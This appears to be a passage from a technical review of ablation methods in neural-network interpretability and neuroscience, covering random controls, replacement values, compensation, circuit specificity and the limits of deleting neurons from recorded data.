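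In its usual approximate form, the test gives that p-value whenever all 100 scores in one list exceed all 100 in the other. With 1,000 samples in 200 groups and the same complete separation, the p-value would have been far smaller, even with no additional neurons or monkeys. The reported p-value is strong evidence that redrawing from these recorded neurons would give the same result, but it can't show how often data from other monkeys would.

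The mouse study has four animals, so the same limit applies. The 12% figure has a standard error of 2.31 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 19%. If the ranked set beats the random sets in all four mice, a one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 1/16, or 0.0625, and drawing 1,000 random sets per mouse instead of ten wouldn't change that p-value.

For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, Kryvosheieva and colleagues split 1,000 sentence pairs into halves and selected the top 1% of units using each half separately. The two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. When they shuffled the labels among grammatical sentences, the overlap was only about 1%. The choice of units is therefore fairly stable when the sentences change.

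The damage from ablating those units is much less stable across models. The average loss of accuracy was 20.91 percentage points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but only 3.9 on average in the other five models. In DeepSeek it was 0.76, less than the 1.68 points that random units cost on average over all seven models. Phenomena with more consistent units didn't show significantly larger losses. The overall average of 7.61 is high largely because of Gemma and Mistral, so testing more models would be more useful than adding to the study's four random draws.

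Wilam's three rows of results come from a single training run of one model. They support a claim about Python constructs in OpenCoder, and Wilam says that nothing in the work extends to a second model.

### The contrast depends on the size of the set

Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran their ablation at three sizes, and the advantage of the selected units varies greatly with size. The losses are in percentage points, averaged over all phenomena and models.

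| Units zeroed | Loss from syntax units | Loss from random units | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 | 1.2 |

The difference is largest at 1% and the ratio is largest at 0.5%, so which size looks best depends on whether one subtracts or divides. A study might have concluded that grammar is spread over many units if it tested only 5%, or concentrated in a few if it tested only 0.5%.

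Most of the change comes from the random sets. Between 1% and 5%, the number of units rises fivefold, but the damage from random units rises more than sevenfold. One possible reason is that larger random sets are more likely to include the unusually large hidden-state dimensions that language models depend on. A unit in this experiment is one dimension at one layer. In a model with 30 layers, a random 1% of units includes a given dimension in at least one layer 26% of the time, while a random 5% does so 79% of the time. If losing that dimension at a single layer disrupts the model, most random sets of 5% would do serious harm. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it could be tested by excluding such dimensions from the random sets.

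A selected set also differs less from a random one as it grows. The top 5% includes many units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences only weakly, and these may matter little more than random units.

The contrast at 1% also shrank, to 7.88 points against 5.82, when the researchers used an average in place of zero. They used a single average over all units in all layers, not a separate one for each unit. In most of the models this average was within about 0.0001 of zero, which makes the two kinds of ablation almost identical, but in GPT2-XL it was often well away from zero.

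This suggests that the extra damage from random units comes from only one or two models. In five of the seven models, the losses from the two kinds of ablation correlated almost perfectly across phenomena. If random ablation was equally unaffected in those five, GPT2-XL and Gemma must account for nearly all of the increase, about 29 points between them. The smaller contrast would then mostly reflect an unsuitable replacement value in those two models.

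### What matching for size rules out

A random set of the same size tests whether the number of units is enough to explain an effect. In *A deep learning based approach identifies regions more relevant than resting‐state networks* (2021), for example, Vieira, Dubois and colleagues trained 50 networks to predict general intelligence from brain scans of 873 people at rest, then averaged the predictions. Each scan recorded activity over time in 360 regions of the cortex.

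When the researchers removed well-known groups of brain regions from the input, such as the visual regions or the default mode network (which is most active at rest), the predictions of intelligence became significantly worse. For each group, they also removed 300 random sets with the same number of regions. Removing a known group never made the predictions significantly worse than removing its random sets did. The number of missing regions was enough to explain the drop, so the drop isn't evidence that these groups are especially important for intelligence.

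They then selected regions by how strongly small changes in a region's activity affected the prediction, using one group of people to make the selection and others to test it. Most of these sets did significantly more damage than random sets of equal size, but the smallest ones, with two and four regions, did not. The number of regions therefore can't fully explain the damage done by the larger sets.

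Matching random sets for the number of units doesn't control for how strongly those units respond. In the random-weight network, the top 13% of units by response size would beat practically every random 13%, so the p-value would be the lowest possible for any number of draws, even though those units have no special role. Magnitude-matched sets address this problem, and Wilam's results suggest that it matters in practice. When Wilam chose neurons without correcting for the strong responses that some give at certain positions in a program, the median extra damage at the end of training was 0.73 nats, compared with 0.40 for the same number of neurons chosen with the correction. Wilam's explanation is that ablating neurons with larger responses does more damage.

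Selected and random units can also differ in location. Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers and found that the units for subject–verb agreement were concentrated in the last layers, whereas a random set spreads over the whole model. Drawing the same number of random units from each layer as the selected set contains would remove this difference.

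A chosen set can also do more damage than every random set tested without being the only set that can do that much. There are about 10²⁶ ways to choose 15 regions out of 360. Even if a chosen set did more damage than all 300 random ones, up to 1% of the possible sets, or about 10²⁴, could do just as much. Vieira and colleagues accept that the sets they found are very likely not unique.

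## When does ablation support a claim about mechanism?

Researchers use ablation to support four claims about a set of units. The weakest is that the set is enough for some readout, such as identifying the image a mouse is looking at. The other three are that the readout fails without the set, that no other set would be enough, and that the units perform a particular computation.

| Claim | Test | Result that counts against it |
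|---|---|---|
| The set is sufficient | Keep the set and silence the rest | The readout fails |
| The set is necessary | Silence the set and keep the rest | The readout survives |
| It is the only such set | Search for other sets that pass the same tests | Another set passes |
| It performs a stated computation | Predict what changing its responses will do on new inputs, then check | The output changes in some other way, or unrelated tasks suffer just as much |

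Claims about sufficiency, necessity and function each need their own evidence, since a set of units can be both sufficient and necessary without having a clear function. Ranked and random curves test only sufficiency and necessity, and only for the sets that were ranked or drawn. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) uses a similar scale with five levels, from correlation to "mechanistic role", and places its own results at the middle level.

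### Units that back each other up, and units that need each other

Suppose two units, A and B, each respond to an input with 1, and a silenced unit gives 0. In one network, the output is the larger of the two responses, so either unit is enough to produce a 1. In another, the output is the smaller of the two, so both are necessary.

| Units kept | Output if either is enough | Output if both are needed |
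|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Removing either unit from the first network does nothing, so a researcher who removed units one at a time would conclude that neither matters. In the second network, neither unit produces any output alone, so a researcher who kept only one unit at a time would reach the same conclusion. Removing either unit from the second network destroys the entire output, so the two single-unit losses add up to twice the network's total output.

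Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measures this with an interaction score. If Δ is the damage from silencing a set, then

$$I(A,B)=\Delta(\{A,B\})-\Delta(\{A\})-\Delta(\{B\}).$$

The score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when either unit alone is enough and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when the network needs both. It is 0 when the effects add up, as a researcher assumes when adding single-unit scores.

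Large language models contain groups of neurons that can compensate for one another's loss. Qin and colleagues found three critical neurons in a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and silenced them one after another. When asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one neuron silenced, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with all three.

When a group is small, researchers can test every combination of its neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* does this for six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that help the model follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The researchers first tested the whole group on 8,000 texts ending in "an", using *KL divergence* to measure how much the model's predictions changed. KL divergence is 0 when the predictions stay the same and grows as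 they differ more.

Silencing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and silencing nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in the same six layers gave only 0.053. Silencing nearly all the feed-forward neurons in those layers, including the six, gave 3.15. This last test matters because any six neurons would look sufficient if silencing the layers had no effect.

The sufficiency result applies only to the layers containing the six neurons. Those neurons can stand in for most of the 86,016 feed-forward neurons in their layers, but the model's attention layers and its other 26 feed-forward layers kept working normally. Oddly, silencing the six neurons did more harm than silencing nearly all the neurons in their layers. The other neurons in those layers may have been pushing the prediction the wrong way.

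The next table shows the average divergence for some of the 64 subsets on 100 texts where the whole group had passed the tests. The researchers switched off the other feed-forward neurons in the six layers, except for a few that they always left on.

| Members of the group kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| All except any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
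| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron can produce most of the group's effect on its own, yet silencing it changes little when the other five remain active. The group is necessary, but no single neuron in it is. Other groups depend more on individual neurons. In the group that copies words from earlier in the text, silencing one of the seven neurons raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

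The researchers found these groups by scoring each neuron on its response multiplied by its gradient. They also tried ranking neurons by response size alone. In a comparison of up to 10,000 groups per method, the combined score found groups that passed the tests on 9.94% of texts, compared with 2.72% for response size and 2.91% for groups with shuffled members. The shuffled groups had a slight advantage over those found by response size, because they still contained neurons that the combined score had chosen. Even so, the result is further evidence that the largest responses are a poor guide to which neurons work together.

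### Choosing the replacement value

The value that replaces a silenced unit's response determines what the test measures. If a unit adds its response *r* times a fixed vector to the output, replacing *r* with *c* changes the output in proportion to *r* − *c*. Suppose the unit's responses to different inputs have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average squared change is then:

| Replacement value | Average squared change |
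|---|---|
| Zero | μ² + σ² |
| The unit's own average | σ² |
| Its response to an unrelated input | 2σ² |

Zeroing a unit removes both the constant part of its response and the part that varies across inputs. Replacing its value with its average, or with its value on another input, keeps the constant part. Using another input's value changes the output more than using the average, because it adds the other input's variation as well as removing the original's.

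Setting a unit's response to zero and replacing it with its average have similar effects when the average is close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) gives an example with weights instead of responses. In a small Gemma model, the damage from replacing weights with the average of the whole matrix was typically within about 2% of the damage from setting them to zero, because that average was tiny compared with the weights it replaced. Using a separate average for each column changed the damage by about 55%.

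Zeroing a unit and setting it to its mean give the most different results when the unit is large and nearly constant, like the massive activations that Sun and colleagues studied. The larger of the two in LLaMA2-13B averages −1,277.5, with a standard deviation of only 14.6, so zeroing it causes more than 7,000 times as much squared change as setting it to its mean. Zeroing both raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, while setting them to their means left it at 4.88.

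Yavuz found a milder case in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that had to choose between two options for a country's capital. Yavuz picked the 12 neurons whose zeroing seemed to matter most and measured the *margin*, the difference between the logits of the right and wrong options. Zeroing these 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons didn't change it. Zeroing the same 12 also cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

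These results are weaker evidence than they seem that the neurons help the model recall capitals. When Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the margin changed by 1% at most. Their typical response was 2.53, and it usually differed from its average by only about 0.12. The model needs the signal, but there is no sign that the signal carries information about Paris or Stockholm. A random control can't reveal this, because randomly chosen neurons rarely have such large and constant responses.

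Keystone neurons differ from both examples because Llama collapses whether Ji and colleagues set the neurons to zero or to their average values. But the researchers used the same average for a neuron at every position in the text. For massive activations, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) uses one average for starting words and another for the rest. Doing the same for keystone neurons would make the result easier to interpret.

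No replacement value is neutral. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, point out that ablation can do damage both by removing information and by putting the network in a state that never occurred in training. To limit the second kind of damage, they replaced each ablated neuron's response with its most common value. They ablated a random half of the attention neurons in several models and measured how often each model still predicted the right answer.

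| Replacement value | OPT-1.3B | Mistral-7B | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1% | 60.1% | 80.3% |
| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% | 47.7% |
| Average | 42.4% | 49.7% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Value from a random input | 26.0% to 29.9% | 17.9% to 27.0% | 39.3% |

The first three replacements gave similar results, which makes sense because most of these neurons have responses centred on zero. Values from random inputs did far more damage. These inputs were strings of random characters, random words, generated text or random pixels, so the neurons carried signals unrelated to the task.

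Setting a unit to zero is a reasonable way to test whether a network needs the unit at all. Replacing the unit's value with its value on a similar input that has a different answer, as Yavuz did, is a better way to test whether the network needs the information the unit carries about a particular input.

### Silencing the wrong thing by accident

Where a researcher sets the value to zero also matters. In GPT-2, each attention head produces a list of numbers, and the layer then mixes the lists from all its heads. Suppose two heads produce 3 and 1, and the layer turns these into their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Zeroing the first head before the mixing gives 1 and −1. Zeroing the first mixed output instead gives 0 and 2, and that 2 still includes the first head's 3.

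Huang found this mistake in existing code and compared the faulty version with the correct one on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The model read four words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. For each head, Huang measured how much the ablation lowered the log-probability of the right word. The two versions' results had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Unrelated rankings would agree about as little, since two random lists of five share 0.17 heads on average.

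The same comparison on a smaller model, DistilGPT2, gave a correlation of 0.001. A mistake like this is easy to miss because the code runs normally and produces a plausible ranking. Huang's corrected code includes an automatic check that it zeroes only the chosen head's numbers.

### When the rest of the network compensates

Removing a unit can also do little damage because other units change their responses. Suppose the output is A + B, where A responds with 1 and a later unit B computes max(0, 1 − A). Setting A to 0 raises B from 0 to 1, so the output stays at 1.

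| | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A silenced | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A silenced, B held at its original value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose unit A alone produces the output of an intact network, while unit B is inactive. Silencing A activates B, which keeps the output the same and makes A look unimportant. Ranking units by response size in the intact network would put B last, even though B is the reason ablation fails to reveal A's role.

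Yavuz cites two earlier findings of this kind in language models. In one, backup attention heads took over when researchers silenced the main ones. In the other, known as the *Hydra effect*, later layers made up for a silenced earlier layer.

Some compensation happens without a backup unit. Transformers rescale the hidden state to a standard size before most steps. For example, a hidden state of (3, 4) has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If the first number is set to zero before rescaling, the result is (0, 1), and the second number is a quarter larger than it would have been.

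Holding later units at their original values, as in the last row of the table, isolates A's direct contribution. It also puts the network in an artificial state, because B would never stay at 0 when A is at 0. Reporting the effect of ablation both with later units held fixed and with them free to change is therefore more informative. A large gap between the two effects shows that the network compensates. If both effects are small, this suggests that the unit contributes little or that another active unit carries the same signal.

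### Is the set the only one?

Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers. This shows that the 18 neurons affect the answer, but removing fewer might have been enough, or removing a different group might have had the same effect.

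Yavuz studied similar questions in three smaller models. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer it, a model has to work out that the main character is Simba and then that the killer is Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model is asked only who the main character is. Across the three models, this made the intermediate answer, such as Simba, more likely than the correct one in 28 of 32 cases. Doing the same with 12 random neurons had this effect in none of the cases.

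Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, at least two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer.

Separate subsets worked more often when the model was less confident. They worked in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact split means little, but simple arithmetic predicts a pattern like this. Suppose ablating each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 2.5, ablating any three neurons changes the answer, and the group contains four separate sets of three. If the margin is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and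 any two sets of eight must share at least four. The neurons are equally interchangeable in both cases, but separate sets can work only in the first.

Finding a separate subset that works would disprove uniqueness, but failing to find one hardly proves it, because one may still exist among the thousands of neurons outside the 12. In practice, a researcher can claim that a set is the smallest in the group tested, which is much weaker than claiming the model has no alternative.

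### Do the units have a particular job?

A claim about computation should predict how the output will change, as well as by how much. The claim about the group of neurons for "an" does well by this standard. After "Diagnostic services play an", Llama's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Silencing the group changes the top prediction to "crucial", at 0.33. "Crucial" fits the meaning but not the article, and general damage is unlikely to cause that error. The ablation doesn't show how the neurons detect the article or work together, which the researchers leave to future work.

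Another approach is to give the network a different way to do the job the units are thought to do. Sun and colleagues think massive activations serve as constant biases in attention, because later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens where they occur. When they trained models with such biases built in, the models didn't develop massive activations. This is better evidence for the proposed job than ablation alone, because it tests what the activations are for.

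In the *Lion King* experiment, the transplanted values raised the logit of the intermediate answer ("Simba") by a median of 4.1 and lowered that of the correct answer ("Scar") by 3.7. But values from an unrelated two-step question also cut the margin by 85% to 92%, nearly enough to change the preferred answer. Much of the effect is therefore disruption that any wrong value would cause, and Yavuz doesn't claim that these neurons represent only the intermediate answer.

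Testing the same units on other inputs helps show whether they do a particular job or are just generally useful. The *Lion King* neurons had much the same effect when Yavuz reworded the question. Yavuz also repeated the procedure on other two-step questions, using the right values for each, and neurons chosen for one question typically cut the margin of another by only 9% to 18%. The neurons from the capital-city test did affect new questions, but only because the model needed their constant signal for all of them. An effect on new questions is therefore good evidence for the proposed job only if it also disappears on inputs that don't require that job.

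Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. A *circuit* is a small part of a network that researchers think produces a behaviour. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani scored every component of the model and kept the top 10%. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples. They did this with two scoring methods, once for large components (attention heads and whole feed-forward layers) and once for single neurons.

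| | Large parts | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's top 10% that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 78% to 89% | 4% to 5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by silencing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 to 5.4 points | 27 to 29 points |

Nearly the same large parts appear in every example of a task, but they aren't specific to it, because silencing another task's circuit does almost as much harm as silencing the task's own. Silencing a task's own neurons does much more harm than silencing another task's, so the neurons are specific, but most of the high-scoring ones change from one example to the next. The shared neurons are only 4% of an example's top 10%, but that is still roughly a thousand neurons in these models.

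Silencing a circuit sometimes reduces accuracy on other tasks too, and sometimes has no effect on its own task. Silencing the large parts that belong only to the addition circuit removed 95% of the models' accuracy on addition, but also 25% of their accuracy on other tasks. In a task about working out which person a sentence refers to, silencing the neuron circuit did not change accuracy.

A claim that "these are the parts that do addition" depends heavily on the scoring method used to find them. Among large parts, the circuits that one scoring method found for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined parts on average. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23%.

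The critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found resemble the large parts in this respect. Their method picks the same neurons for any text of more than about ten words or word pieces, and silencing them ruins everything the model does. Because the model needs these neurons for every task, silencing them reveals little about how it does any one task.

After correcting the ablation code, Huang also tested whether particular attention heads help the network copy words. Huang chose the five most important heads using half of the word-copying examples and tested them on the other half. Silencing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws lowered it as much, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

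But silencing the same heads also raised the loss on simple addition by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds as much as on copying. The difference between the two tasks wasn't clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). Measuring accuracy would have missed the effect on addition, because GPT-2 small got none of the additions right to begin with. The heads matter for copying, but these results don't show that copying is their specific function.

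### Many units can mean few directions

How concentrated a representation looks also depends on whether one counts units or directions. Suppose 100 units all give the same response, +1 to one kind of input and −1 to another. Each unit has 1% of the energy, so it takes 81 units, whichever are chosen, to reach a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the ranked curve is no steeper than the random one. But all the activity lies along a single direction, in which every unit changes equally. A curve plotted over directions instead of units therefore reaches 1 at the first step.

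In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that it took 2,782 neurons to account for 80% of the variance in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, but only 42 principal components. Some gap is expected, because the top components capture at least as much variance as any equal number of neurons, but a gap this large shows that the neurons' responses are strongly correlated.

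Dey and colleagues also found that, in most layers, removing the top components lowered accuracy faster than removing the same number of top neurons. But each top component holds more variance than a top neuron, so a fairer test would remove components and neurons that hold equal shares of the variance.

Counting directions doesn't always make a layer look simple. *NISP* (2017), a paper on shrinking networks, reports that the next layer of AlexNet needs more than half of its components (2,234 of 4,096) to explain 95% of the variance. The higher threshold probably accounts for much of the difference between the two layers.

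*Local vs distributed representations* (2024) points out that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns, which is one argument for using directions instead. But a network applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, so neurons aren't an arbitrary choice of axes. Li and Subramani also tried features from sparse autoencoders in one model and found them about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Changing the kind of unit doesn't seem to be enough to find units that are both specific and consistent.

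Finding that a few directions carry a representation doesn't show that a few units do. In the 100-unit example, removing one direction changes all 100 units.

### Removing a neuron from a decoder and silencing it in an animal

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes ablation in an artificial network as silencing a unit, letting the network run and seeing what it does. The equivalent in neuroscience is to silence living neurons and watch the animal. In the mouse study, Wang and colleagues instead removed neurons from the recorded data that they fed to their own trained network. The mice had seen the images long before, with every neuron firing as usual.

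Deleting a neuron from recorded data and silencing it in the animal can give opposite results. Suppose neuron A excites neurons B and C, which make a mouse press a lever, and a decoder predicts the press from all three. Deleting A from the data barely reduces the decoder's accuracy, because the recorded responses of B and C already include A's influence. Silencing A in the mouse would quiet B and C as well, and the mouse might not press the lever.

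The reverse can happen with a neuron D that receives a copy of the signal but has no influence on the lever press. A decoder may rely heavily on D because its signal is strong and clean, even though silencing D in the mouse would not affect the lever press.

For some purposes, the decoder is what matters. An engineer building a brain-machine interface needs to know how well it will work when electrodes fail, and deleting neurons from the recorded data is a good way to find out. The 12% figure from the mouse study is an answer to this kind of question.

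To support Buzsáki's hypothesis that a small fraction of neurons does most of the cortex's processing, researchers would have to intervene in the brain. They could train mice to tell images apart, then use light to silence neurons they had made light-sensitive. They would need to compare silencing the most responsive neurons with silencing random groups that fire about as much in total, and check that the mice could still do an unrelated task.

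Yoshida and Ohki's recordings suggest that a different group of neurons responds most strongly to each image. If so, the researchers would have to silence a different group for each image, which is much harder than silencing the same neurons every time. And if the mice did just as well with those neurons silent, that wouldn't prove that the strong responses normally go unused, because other neurons might have taken over.
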